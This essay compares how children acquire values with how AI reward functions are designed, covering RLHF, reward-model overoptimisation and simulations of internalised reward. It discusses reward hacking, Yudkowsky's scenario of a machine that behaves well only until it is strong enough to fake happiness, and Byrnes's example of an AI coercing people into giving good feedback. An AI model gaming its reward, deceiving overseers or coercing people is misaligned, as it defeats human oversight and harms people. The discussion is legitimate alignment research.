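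A small shared environment is evidence against parents being the source of the differences between people. If Carol's mother made her ashamed of playing in the mud, she presumably did the same to Carol's brother, and both should care about tidiness more than the children next door. Minsky can reply that the two may have become attached to different people, or that Carol's brother was never as attached to their mother. Parents may also affect each child differently. One boy may accept his father's strictness while his brother rebels against it, and a twin study would count this as unshared environment. In that case, parents matter a great deal but don't reliably pass on their own standards.

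Children could still learn values from other sources. A child may take many of hers from the older children she admires, as Byrnes expects.

### Where the home does matter

Parents have clearer effects on which particular things people value. Byrnes cites twin research in which the shared environment strongly affected which political party people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were. Upbringing also strongly affects which religion people belong to. For example, a woman's upbringing largely explains whether the tradition she values is Catholic or Muslim, though genes may help explain how much she values tradition.

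Byrnes also thinks parents can make children aware of options they might not discover themselves. Someone who grew up in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there, because she knows what it is like. Everyone discovers lying and showing off without help, so parents have less influence over whether a child ends up liking either. A questionnaire about kindness, power and pleasure covers things every child has tried, so it would miss most of this kind of parental influence.

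More recent evidence suggests that parents can also affect broader attitudes. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order and convention over social change, and one of the questions was whether obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to a good life. Parents influenced this attitude beyond the genes they passed on, but they had no clear non-genetic effect on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others.

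The researchers had expected genes to matter more in the older groups, as twins left home and chose their own surroundings, but they found no significant increase. Instead, experiences that only twins share affected authoritarianism more in adulthood than at 15. This is some of the best evidence that upbringing can affect values into adulthood, but it is limited. The researchers measured each attitude with only four questions, and they tested each person once, so the older twins were different people from the younger ones.

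Antisocial behaviour is another exception to Harris's conclusion. Rhee and Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed about 16% of the differences in antisocial behaviour to the shared environment. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that shared-environment effects on several abnormal traits are fairly large and last into adulthood. But siblings also share a neighbourhood and may get into trouble together, so the effect needn't come from parents. Antisocial behaviour also doesn't necessarily reflect a person's values, since someone can steal without thinking that stealing is right.

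Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied the origins of callousness, meaning a lack of guilt and concern for others, in 561 adoptive families. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, even though they had little or no contact with these mothers. But this inherited risk no longer predicted callousness when adoptive mothers gave a lot of praise and encouragement, so the effect of a child's genes can depend on the home.

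In another adoption study, parents were harsher towards callous children, and Byrnes objects that the children's behaviour probably caused the harshness. Similarly, in Hyde and colleagues' study, easy toddlers may have received more praise because they were easy. Hyde and colleagues measured praise at 18 months and callousness at 27 months, which partly addresses this problem, but a child may already be difficult at 18 months. The toddlers were also much too young to show whether the benefit would last.

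Severe deprivation has lasting effects. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages. Those who had spent more than six months there still had more problems as young adults, including inattention and being too familiar with strangers. Children who left earlier did about as well as adoptees born in Britain. If attachment determines whose praise can change a child's goals, a child who treats strangers like family might take her goals from almost anyone. But the study didn't measure values, and such deprivation is far outside the range Harris was describing.

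### Differences between cultures

Twin studies usually compare families within one country, so they can't detect the effect of living in that country. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 34 countries in 2019, 94% of people in Sweden said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% in Nigeria. Byrnes quotes a finding that 60% of parents in rural Turkey said obedience was the trait they most valued in children, while 18% said independence. Such values can change much faster than genes. In the mid-twentieth century, most American women stopped breastfeeding within a generation, and many later took it up again.

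Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared value surveys from dozens of countries and found more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most. Conformity was the main exception. This fits the German finding that parents influence authoritarian attitudes, since conformity and authoritarian attitudes both concern obedience and convention. But Kandler and colleagues found no parental effect on conformity in the younger children, so the pattern is far from certain.

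Cultural differences are strong evidence that people learn some of their values, but they don't show who does the teaching. A Swedish child learns from her friends, school and television as well as her parents. Rapid change in a culture's values suggests that parents are often not the main source, since many people must have adopted views their own parents rejected.

### Studies that could separate parents from everyone else

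One useful design compares children with their mothers and with their mothers' identical twins. The children are equally related to both women, as *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* explains, but only their mothers raised them. If the children's values correlate at 0.20 with their mothers' and at 0.12 with their aunts', the difference suggests that living with their mothers mattered. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* describes larger designs that can reduce bias in the estimates by adding comparisons among other relatives of twins. Researchers would still need to check that the mothers hadn't picked up their values from their children.

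A study of adoptees could separate the influence of parents from that of the surrounding culture. Researchers would measure how much adoptive parents value obedience when they take in a baby, then test the adoptees at 40, long after they have left home. If adoptees from strict homes still valued obedience more than those from relaxed homes in the same town, their parents would have had a lasting effect. If all the adoptees resembled their neighbours, the town would be a more likely source of their values than the parents. Agencies would have to place babies without matching them to families, because otherwise inherited differences could explain why adoptees from strict and relaxed homes differed.

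Neither design would show what parents could achieve with methods that hardly any parents use now. To test that, researchers would have to teach a random half of a large group of parents a new way of praising and correcting their children, then compare the two groups of children's values decades later.

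## Three ways to give an artificial learner its values

Parents have to work with the drives their child already has, but engineers can choose an artificial learner's reward function. They can write it by hand, train a machine to read people's feelings and use its readings as the reward, or train a network on people's choices between pairs of answers. These designs differ in how much the engineers settle in advance and how much they leave for people's reactions to change.

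### Writing the reward by hand

With a hand-written reward, the designer decides what counts as good, and the learner only has to learn how to achieve it. This works well for chess, because the rules define winning, but most other things people want are harder to define.

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was training an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. A reward for racing well would have had to cover laps, track position and the other boats, so he rewarded points in the game instead. The agent soon left the track for a harbour where power-ups kept reappearing, and drove in circles there indefinitely. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal in a way its designers did not intend.

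The boat resembles the virtual dog that paced outside the house because each step forward earned a treat. Children also exploit rewards. Christian describes how the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, and she tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again. A father who wants a clean floor can see what has gone wrong and stop praising, but Amodei's reward function contained nothing about racing, so more skill would only have made the boat better at going in circles.

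A designer could try to list everything that matters, but Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody could finish the list. Someone buying an ordinary product may care about its price, safety, looks, size and effect on the environment. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she would have to score the product on each and decide how much each counts. People are also unaware of many of the standards they use, so they can't write them down.

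Hand-written rewards still work where a reliable test exists. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun points out that engineers can check programs and mathematical proofs by running them. But the reward is only as good as the test. If the tests for a sorting program always use the same five lists, an agent can earn full marks by memorising the five answers.

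### A machine that learns to recognise happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought machines should have an innate emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of a list of rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he objected to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human. Laws are ambiguous and take judgment to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

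Engineers would produce this love in two stages. They would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that happy people would act as a reward and unhappy people as a punishment. The intelligent machines could also learn to predict how happy people will be in future, and those predictions would also act as rewards or punishments.

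In this design, one machine learns the standard and another is judged by it. For the second machine, the standard is inborn, much as Byrnes thinks the drive for approval is inborn in children.

Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people rate their happiness at 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and the death of the third would raise it to 8. Hibbard took a mother's love as his model instead, because a mother values each child and gives her energy where it is needed. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give a machine any interests of its own.

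### Would it settle for smiley faces?

Yudkowsky thought this design would be fatal. In a 2003 email exchange, he argued that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could earn its reward by giving everyone a drug that made them euphoric, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered by comparing the machine to a baby. Babies love their mothers at first because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles. As they learn, they connect these simple values to a rich understanding of who their mother is. Hibbard expected any truly intelligent machine to do the same. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

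He was surely right about himself, but the example assumes an answer to the main question about children. If his love is only a prediction of pleasant sounds, the tape recorder should satisfy him just as well. Since it wouldn't, either he has learned a new standard from experience or his inborn rewards always responded to more than sounds. A machine whose reward function responds only to signs of happiness might have neither a learned standard nor more complex built-in rewards.

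The dispute sharpened in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

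Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Re: Two draft papers* that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way people would. Any computer can tell a photograph of a woman from a smiley because the pixels differ, but nothing in the pixels shows whether either picture is a good example of happiness.

He developed the point in *Magical Categories* (2008). Suppose the machine's training examples include three smiles marked as good, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as bad. Later it encounters its first molecular smiley. Both a rule that counts the smiley as a smile and one that doesn't would fit all the training examples.

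The number of such rules doubles with each new kind of object the machine meets. If it meets ten, and each could count as good or bad, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort them, all consistent with what it learned. The number of possible images is far larger. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures of that size. Which rule a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. A more intelligent learner may still pick a rule that its makers wouldn't, because the pictures don't contain information about what its makers wanted.

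Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to recognise cloudy weather. He warns that the story may not be true. But even a much larger network trained only on those photographs would have had no better basis for learning to detect tanks rather than cloudy weather.

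Sometimes people haven't yet decided how to sort a new case. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became a public dispute. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't learn from them whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody there was on life support.

His last objection applies even if the machine classifies every face exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can make people smile only by pleasing them, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles and be rewarded without producing the feeling that makes people value a smile.

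A reader of the essay added that the machine would have another reason to behave well at first. The few smiles it got from its programmers would be worth almost nothing compared with those it could manufacture later, so it would mainly be trying not to alarm the programmers.

Hibbard's proposed machine would use voices, body language, and perhaps health and wealth as signs of happiness, as well as smiles. A person whose face was wired to smile would score badly on most of these. This makes cheating harder, but a powerful machine might be able to fake the other signs too.

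By 2004 Hibbard had given up on fixing the recogniser in advance. In his new design, the recogniser would keep learning, and its reward would be the agreement of the people it currently recognised. A separate process would learn how to act, with people's happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) moves further from his original proposal. It warns about systems that seek to maximise rewards from their environment, and includes the utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible history of the world, in the agent's own definition.

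Hibbard's expectation about recognition looks more plausible now than it did in 2006. A current language model can explain why a galaxy full of smileys wouldn't be a happy one, so a capable machine is less likely to mistake a smiley for a happy person. But Yudkowsky's last objection doesn't depend on that mistake.

### Learning from people's comparisons

Engineers can also have a machine infer the reward function from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Christian describes a Stanford team that used it in the late 2000s to teach a radio-controlled helicopter to do stunts. Human pilots demonstrated the stunts, and the system inferred what they were trying to achieve. Such a machine must also get the point of view right. If it sees a woman reaching for her coffee, it should learn to fetch coffee for her, not to seek coffee for itself.

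This method doesn't work when people can't demonstrate what they want. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They couldn't describe a backflip in numbers or perform one with a joystick, but anyone can recognise one. The robot began by moving at random, and a person watched two clips at a time and chose the one that looked slightly more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made over about an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

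RLHF applies the same idea to language models. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it on example answers. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and people compare them. The engineers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

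The reward model's scores have to predict people's choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that A will win about 73% of such comparisons.

Each real choice then corrects the scores in proportion to how surprising it was. If the person chooses A, the correction moving the scores apart is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and if she chooses B, it is 0.73 in the other direction. This is similar to the baby's learning about the smile, where the value moved most when the milk was least expected.

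The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. A high score therefore means only that an answer is better than others, and the best of several terrible answers can win every comparison.

The 73% could also mean either that everyone slightly prefers A, or that most people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. A single score for each answer can't represent this difference. Christian says that RLHF produces the response a focus group would approve of most, which leaves open who should be in the group.

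### Keeping close to the starting model

If the score were all that mattered, training would push the language model towards anything the reward model happened to overrate, including strange text that nobody had ever compared. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward for an answer y becomes

R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely than it used to be costs more.

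The policy with the highest average reward is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

so each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose A and B, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible answers. The table shows how often the fully trained model would give A.

| Penalty strength β | If the starting model gave A half the time | If the starting model gave A 1% of the time |
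|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 99.6% |

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β = 1, the trained model gives A exactly as often as people are expected to prefer it. With β = 0.1, it gives A almost every time, although people would choose B in more than a quarter of comparisons. A strong penalty can also keep a good answer rare if the starting model rarely gave it. The starting model is therefore a little like an inheritance, and β determines how far feedback can move the learner away from it.

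### Which network has learned the standard?

In RLHF, the network that learns a standard from people is usually the reward model, not the language model. After training, engineers can delete the reward model, and the language model will keep writing the same kind of answers.

We don't know what else has changed in the language model, just as we didn't know what else had changed in the girl who stopped pulling the cat's tail. The model may have picked up habits of phrasing, learned to predict what raters like, come to treat helpfulness as good in itself, or even learned to flatter people. All of these could earn the same scores in training, because the reward depends only on the answers.

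Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that an answer's score is β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] plus a constant, which cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same request. The model's own probabilities therefore contain the scores, but a model that is more likely to write one answer than another won't necessarily judge that answer to be better when someone else writes it.

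Researchers could check this by asking the trained model to compare answers written by other people. If its judgments hadn't moved closer to the raters', it would probably have learned only how to write. If they had, it would have learned something about the raters' standard, though it might still not use that standard when choosing its own actions.

### Standards written in words

Engineers can also write the standard down and have a language model apply it. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained on the revised answers. It also compares pairs of answers by those principles, and its choices replace some of the human choices used to train the reward model.

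OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains the reasons for the values it describes, and keeps absolute rules for a few cases.

Hibbard's complaint that Asimov's laws are ambiguous also applies to principles. Suppose a principle favours the more honest of two answers to a patient who asks about her illness. One answer is blunt, and the other gives the same facts gently but puts the worst of them last. The principle's wording doesn't settle which is more honest, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about honesty from human writing, whereas Asimov's laws came with no learned model to interpret them.

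A model that judges by written principles makes its mistakes consistently. If it always takes bluntness for honesty, it will do so in a million comparisons, whereas a crowd of people would make different mistakes that partly cancel out. But people can read a written principle, argue about it and change it, which they can't easily do with the numbers inside a reward model.

| Design | What sets the standard | What can change it later |
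|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | The designer's rule | The designer rewrites the rule |
| Fixed happiness recogniser | Examples of happy and unhappy people | Nothing, once engineers have wired it in |
| Happiness recogniser that keeps learning | People's agreement with its judgments | People's later reactions |
| RLHF | People's comparisons of answers | New comparisons, if engineers collect them |
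| Written principles | A text, as a model interprets it | A new text or a different model to interpret it |

### Mothers, guardrails and caregivers

Hibbard's idea of a machine with a mother's love came up again on 12 August 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*, he said that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants" so that machines would still care about us once they were smarter and more powerful than us.

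Hinton doesn't expect people to stay in charge by keeping AI submissive. ABC 17 News reports that he warned that much smarter machines would find ways around our control, and might control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only example he could give of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby (Fortune, 2025). He was still repeating the idea in February 2026, according to a TechCentral.ie (2026) columnist who calls it sexist.

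The example is weaker than it sounds, because a crying baby can get his mother out of bed, but she decides what he eats and when he goes home. Christian notes that looking after children often means refusing what they ask for. An AI with a mother's instincts might therefore overrule people for their own good, and those people would have to hope that it was right.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Hinton on LinkedIn. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". Such a system could act only to achieve the goals people gave it, within hard-wired guardrails. These would include empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared the guardrails to animals' evolved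 instincts, such as the urge to protect their young.

LeCun presents this as agreement, but his guardrails include subservience, and Hinton had just said that submission wouldn't work. Hinton would rely on the machine's concern for people to restrain it, whereas LeCun would also restrict what it can do.

LeCun's earlier design, described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, has an "intrinsic cost" module that computes the machine's immediate discomfort, for example when it suffers damage or breaks a built-in rule. Training can't alter this module. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort, and the machine tries to keep total discomfort low over the long run. With the signs reversed, the intrinsic cost is a reward function and the critic is a value function, so LeCun's machine would resemble a child as Byrnes describes one.

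The knife rule might be practical to build in, since a robot can detect whether someone is close to its arm. Empathy is much harder, because the module would have to recognise suffering, and nobody can write a complete rule for that. Engineers would probably have to train a recogniser and then freeze it, as in Hibbard's original design, so the same objections would apply.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already suggested a model of care in which the machine is the child, rather than the mother as in Hinton's picture. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she points out that people have always had to bring up intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Parents, grandparents and teachers do this by passing on what earlier generations valued while giving children a safe place to try out something new.

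She doubts that a machine should simply serve the goals people already have, for two reasons. First, people often don't know what they want, or want contradictory things, like a writer who would rather finish her column but can't stop scrolling through bad news. Second, a truly intelligent machine would have to recognise when a change in the world meant that its goals should change too. A guardrail that nobody can retrain would prepare it for a case like Terri Schiavo's no better than pictures from ancient Greece would.

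Gopnik's comparison still depends on a learner that responds to care, and Byrnes and Yudkowsky would say that children respond because of drives that a machine lacks. Gopnik rejects the choice between nature and nurture as the wrong framework in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler podcast recorded in October 2025. An engineer can't avoid the choice as easily, because she has to put something into the machine before anyone can raise it.

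She would also have to decide how much freedom to allow the learner. When teenagers reject their parents' values, the harm they can do is usually limited, and they often accept some of those values later. If a powerful machine rejected its makers' values, its makers might not have time to find out whether it would later accept any of them.

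## Whether an internalised standard holds when the caregiver is gone

Many people keep to what their parents taught them after the parents die or move away. Psychologists call this internalisation, the process by which a standard first applied by others comes to guide the learner in their absence. Feedback also stops for an AI model when engineers finish training it and release it. If a learner behaved well only because approval was rewarding, its good behaviour should fade once the feedback stops, as the baby's liking for the smile did when the milk stopped.

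*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated one way a learner could internalise a caregiver's standard. As with Minsky's internal imprimer, the learner builds a model of its caregiver, and that model keeps rewarding the learner after the caregiver has left.

### A caregiver who leaves

The learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three obstacles and one green square. Each episode lasts up to 20 steps, and at each step the learner can turn on the spot or move forward. Moving forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, and there is no other reward for getting there.

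If the green square is four moves away, walking there earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 while the caregiver is present. Without her, the same walk earns −0.18 and turning on the spot earns 0, so a learner that wants as much reward as possible should stop walking. An ordinary learner did stop. Its performance improved steadily for 6,000 episodes, then fell to zero soon after the caregiver left.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner an extra network, the internalised social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict how much she will reward each action in each situation. After she leaves, its predictions replace her rewards. The learner's total reward at each step is

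U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is only the penalty for moving. R_s is the social reward from the caregiver, and R_i is the internal model's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the learner receives either her reward or the prediction. After she left, this learner carried on with no measurable loss.

In the equation, something that predicts reward becomes rewarding itself, which is the step missing from Cadenas's account. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built this step in, so the simulation shows that it would work, not that children take it. The new reward lasts because the internal model trains only on what the caregiver did while she was there. An ordinary learner counts each unrewarded visit to the green square as a 0, but this one treats it as missing information.

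The learner must therefore know whether the caregiver is present. Suppose a father sits reading and doesn't look up when his daughter shares her toys. He is present (P = 1) but doesn't respond (R_s = 0), so she would gradually stop sharing, although she would have continued if he had left the house. Real children are probably better at telling a distracted parent from an indifferent one.

### Knowing what to do without knowing how

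A standard is more useful if it also works in places the caregiver never saw. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners for 6,000 episodes on grids with one block, then moved them to grids with five. Learners that kept learning from their internal reward for another 6,000 episodes after the caregiver left did better than learners that stopped learning when she left. The learners using internal reward also did about as well as learners that still received the caregiver's rewards, although ten runs of each kind may be too few to detect a small difference.

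The internal reward probably still worked with the extra blocks because its task is simpler than a policy's. A policy has to get a whole series of moves right, and one new block can make the series fail. The reward model only has to score one move at a time, and reaching the green square looks much the same however many blocks there are.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, had found a similar advantage. Their learners began each life with a random policy and inherited only a reward function. Over many lifetimes, a program adjusted this inherited reward so that learners would earn more of the reward the designers cared about. The researchers then changed the controls, swapping left with right and up with down. Policies carried over from earlier training did badly because they relied on the old controls. New learners with the inherited reward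 still learned what to do, even when they used a different learning algorithm.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing "what" to do and knowing "how". A girl who has learned that toys belong on a shelf can tidy a bedroom she has never seen, which she couldn't do if she had learned only to take three steps to the left and let go. But a reward takes longer to have an effect, because the learner still has to work out how to earn it.

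The inherited rewards could even prepare learners for change. In one world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, and the reward began to discourage learners from going to the better object a few episodes before each swap. This was possible because the swaps had come at the same interval in many earlier lifetimes, and because the designers' reward was used throughout to evaluate the results. The learner on the grid has no such outside measure once its caregiver is gone.

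### Learning to help

In another version of the grid, a boulder blocks a second agent's path to the green square. The learner can help by moving it, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the second agent reaches the square. The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. An ordinary learner then stopped helping, while one with an internal reward went on helping in new grids.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they are generous. The learner finds the other agent's arrival rewarding, but the experiment doesn't show that the learner understands that the other agent wants to get there.

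The learner also learned the right goal only because the caregiver rewarded the right event. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it would be more natural to praise the learner as soon as it moves the boulder, since its part is then done. Their learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal, because it can't tell means from ends. After the caregiver left, it might move boulders that were in nobody's way. A child who treats praise as a message could work out why the boulder needed moving, but this learner doesn't infer what the caregiver meant by a reward.

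The simulation also can't show whether children learn or inherit the desire for social reward, because that reward (R_s) is part of the learner's utility function from the start. The grid is a toy world with one caregiver, who rewards one thing and never makes a mistake.

In this setup, nobody replaces the caregiver when she leaves. In real life, a girl who leaves home meets friends, colleagues and perhaps a husband, who also react to what she does. P is then 1 again, with a different R_s, and her internal model would begin to learn their standards instead. Such a learner could keep its parents' values indefinitely if it lived alone, but could lose them within a few years of going to university. This would fit the twin studies that found that parents have little lasting influence on most values.

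### Too few lessons

When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward model on only a twelfth of the data, the model made errors that the learner exploited. After the caregiver left, the learner reached the green square less often, even though its internal reward rose. It had learned to move in loops that the model wrongly scored as good.

Small errors can cause this. If the model wrongly gives 0.05 for each step spent turning on the spot, a learner that turns for all 20 steps collects 1.0, more than twice what the green square is worth. This is reward hacking, but the faulty reward is now inside the learner, so the learner scores higher than before by its own standard.

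More lessons help a great deal on the grid. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's error to about a tenth. If the error is 0.1 after 100 rewards, it is 0.01 after 200 and 0.001 after 400, so the second hundred rewards remove 0.09 and the next two hundred only 0.009. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use this to say when a learner is ready for independence:

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

Here n is the amount of feedback so far, B is the benefit of an internal model as accurate as that feedback has made it, and C is the burden of the feedback on both sides. The learner should leave when one more lesson would add more to C than to B. A young learner can't judge this well, because it doesn't know what it will face later. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cultural evolution could instead produce a length of childhood that works on average.

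Even a reward that works well can fail when the learner meets a shortcut that wasn't there during training. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a search program to find drives that help a learner with its tasks. Each candidate gave the learner four needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop them, and to open or close things. The reward for satisfying a need was the resulting fall in

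V = Σ w h²

where h is the current size of each need, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. Every need started each episode at 0.5. With the drives that the search selected, V started at about 0.64, and the internal reward for a whole episode could never add up to more than that.

These drives helped learners on a task that the search hadn't used, but the learners solved it in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 when the reward included events tailored to that task. Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added a free action that set every need to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode gave the full 0.64 at once. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was lower than for learners with no internal drives.

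A learner could have pressed the button and then solved the task. But once its needs are at zero, it gets no reward for picking up a key or opening a door, so the drives stop guiding it. The search for drives had never included such a button, so it had not selected against drives that a learner could exploit by pressing one.

An upbringing can leave the same gap. Suppose a boy is proud of his good marks and goes to a school where cheating is impossible. He may seem to value learning, and may believe he does. Whether he was proud of the learning or the marks starts to matter only when he gets to university and finds out he can buy essays.

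### How hard to push a learned reward

Engineers who use RLHF face the same problem with their reward model. If training pushes too hard for a high score, the answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly a learned standard fails when a language model is optimised against it. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models to score highly on one of the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

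One of their methods was to have the language model write many answers and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The gold score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) The number α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors count as d grows. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would change like this:

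| Distance from the starting model | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.25 |

At a distance of 4, the improvement is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before training. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which rises and falls more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. So engineers can't avoid the decline just by leaving out the reward model.

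Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model and only made training stop earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

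They also calculated the effect of the caregiver returning periodically, which here means engineers collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model between stages of training. Dividing training into k equal stages raises the final gold score by βd log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four stages instead of one would add about 1.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, which the researchers didn't test.

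Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much feedback a given amount of optimisation needs. They proved, for a simplified model, that the possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, or d². Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, pushing harder brings little further benefit and risks making the answers worse.

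The limit rises slowly with more feedback because it depends on √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6, and so raises the limit by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a large gold model and smaller reward models, and their formula fitted the best scores very well. For the smallest reward models, a formula with log M instead of its square root fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the gains are slow either way. The experiments used neither real human preferences nor a language model trained on the reward.

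On the grid, by contrast, doubling the number of lessons removed most of the error. The two studies measure different things, and the grid also has only one simple rule to learn. People's standards for a good answer are probably more like their standards for a good life, which no number of examples can fully cover.

### When to stop training desires

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a dilemma about a future AI that learns the way he thinks brains do. One process learns how the world works, and another adjusts the AI's desires to match the reward function more and more closely. If this continues long enough, the AI will want whatever the function actually rewards, including its mistakes. For instance, if people's feedback is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap their families to make them give good feedback.

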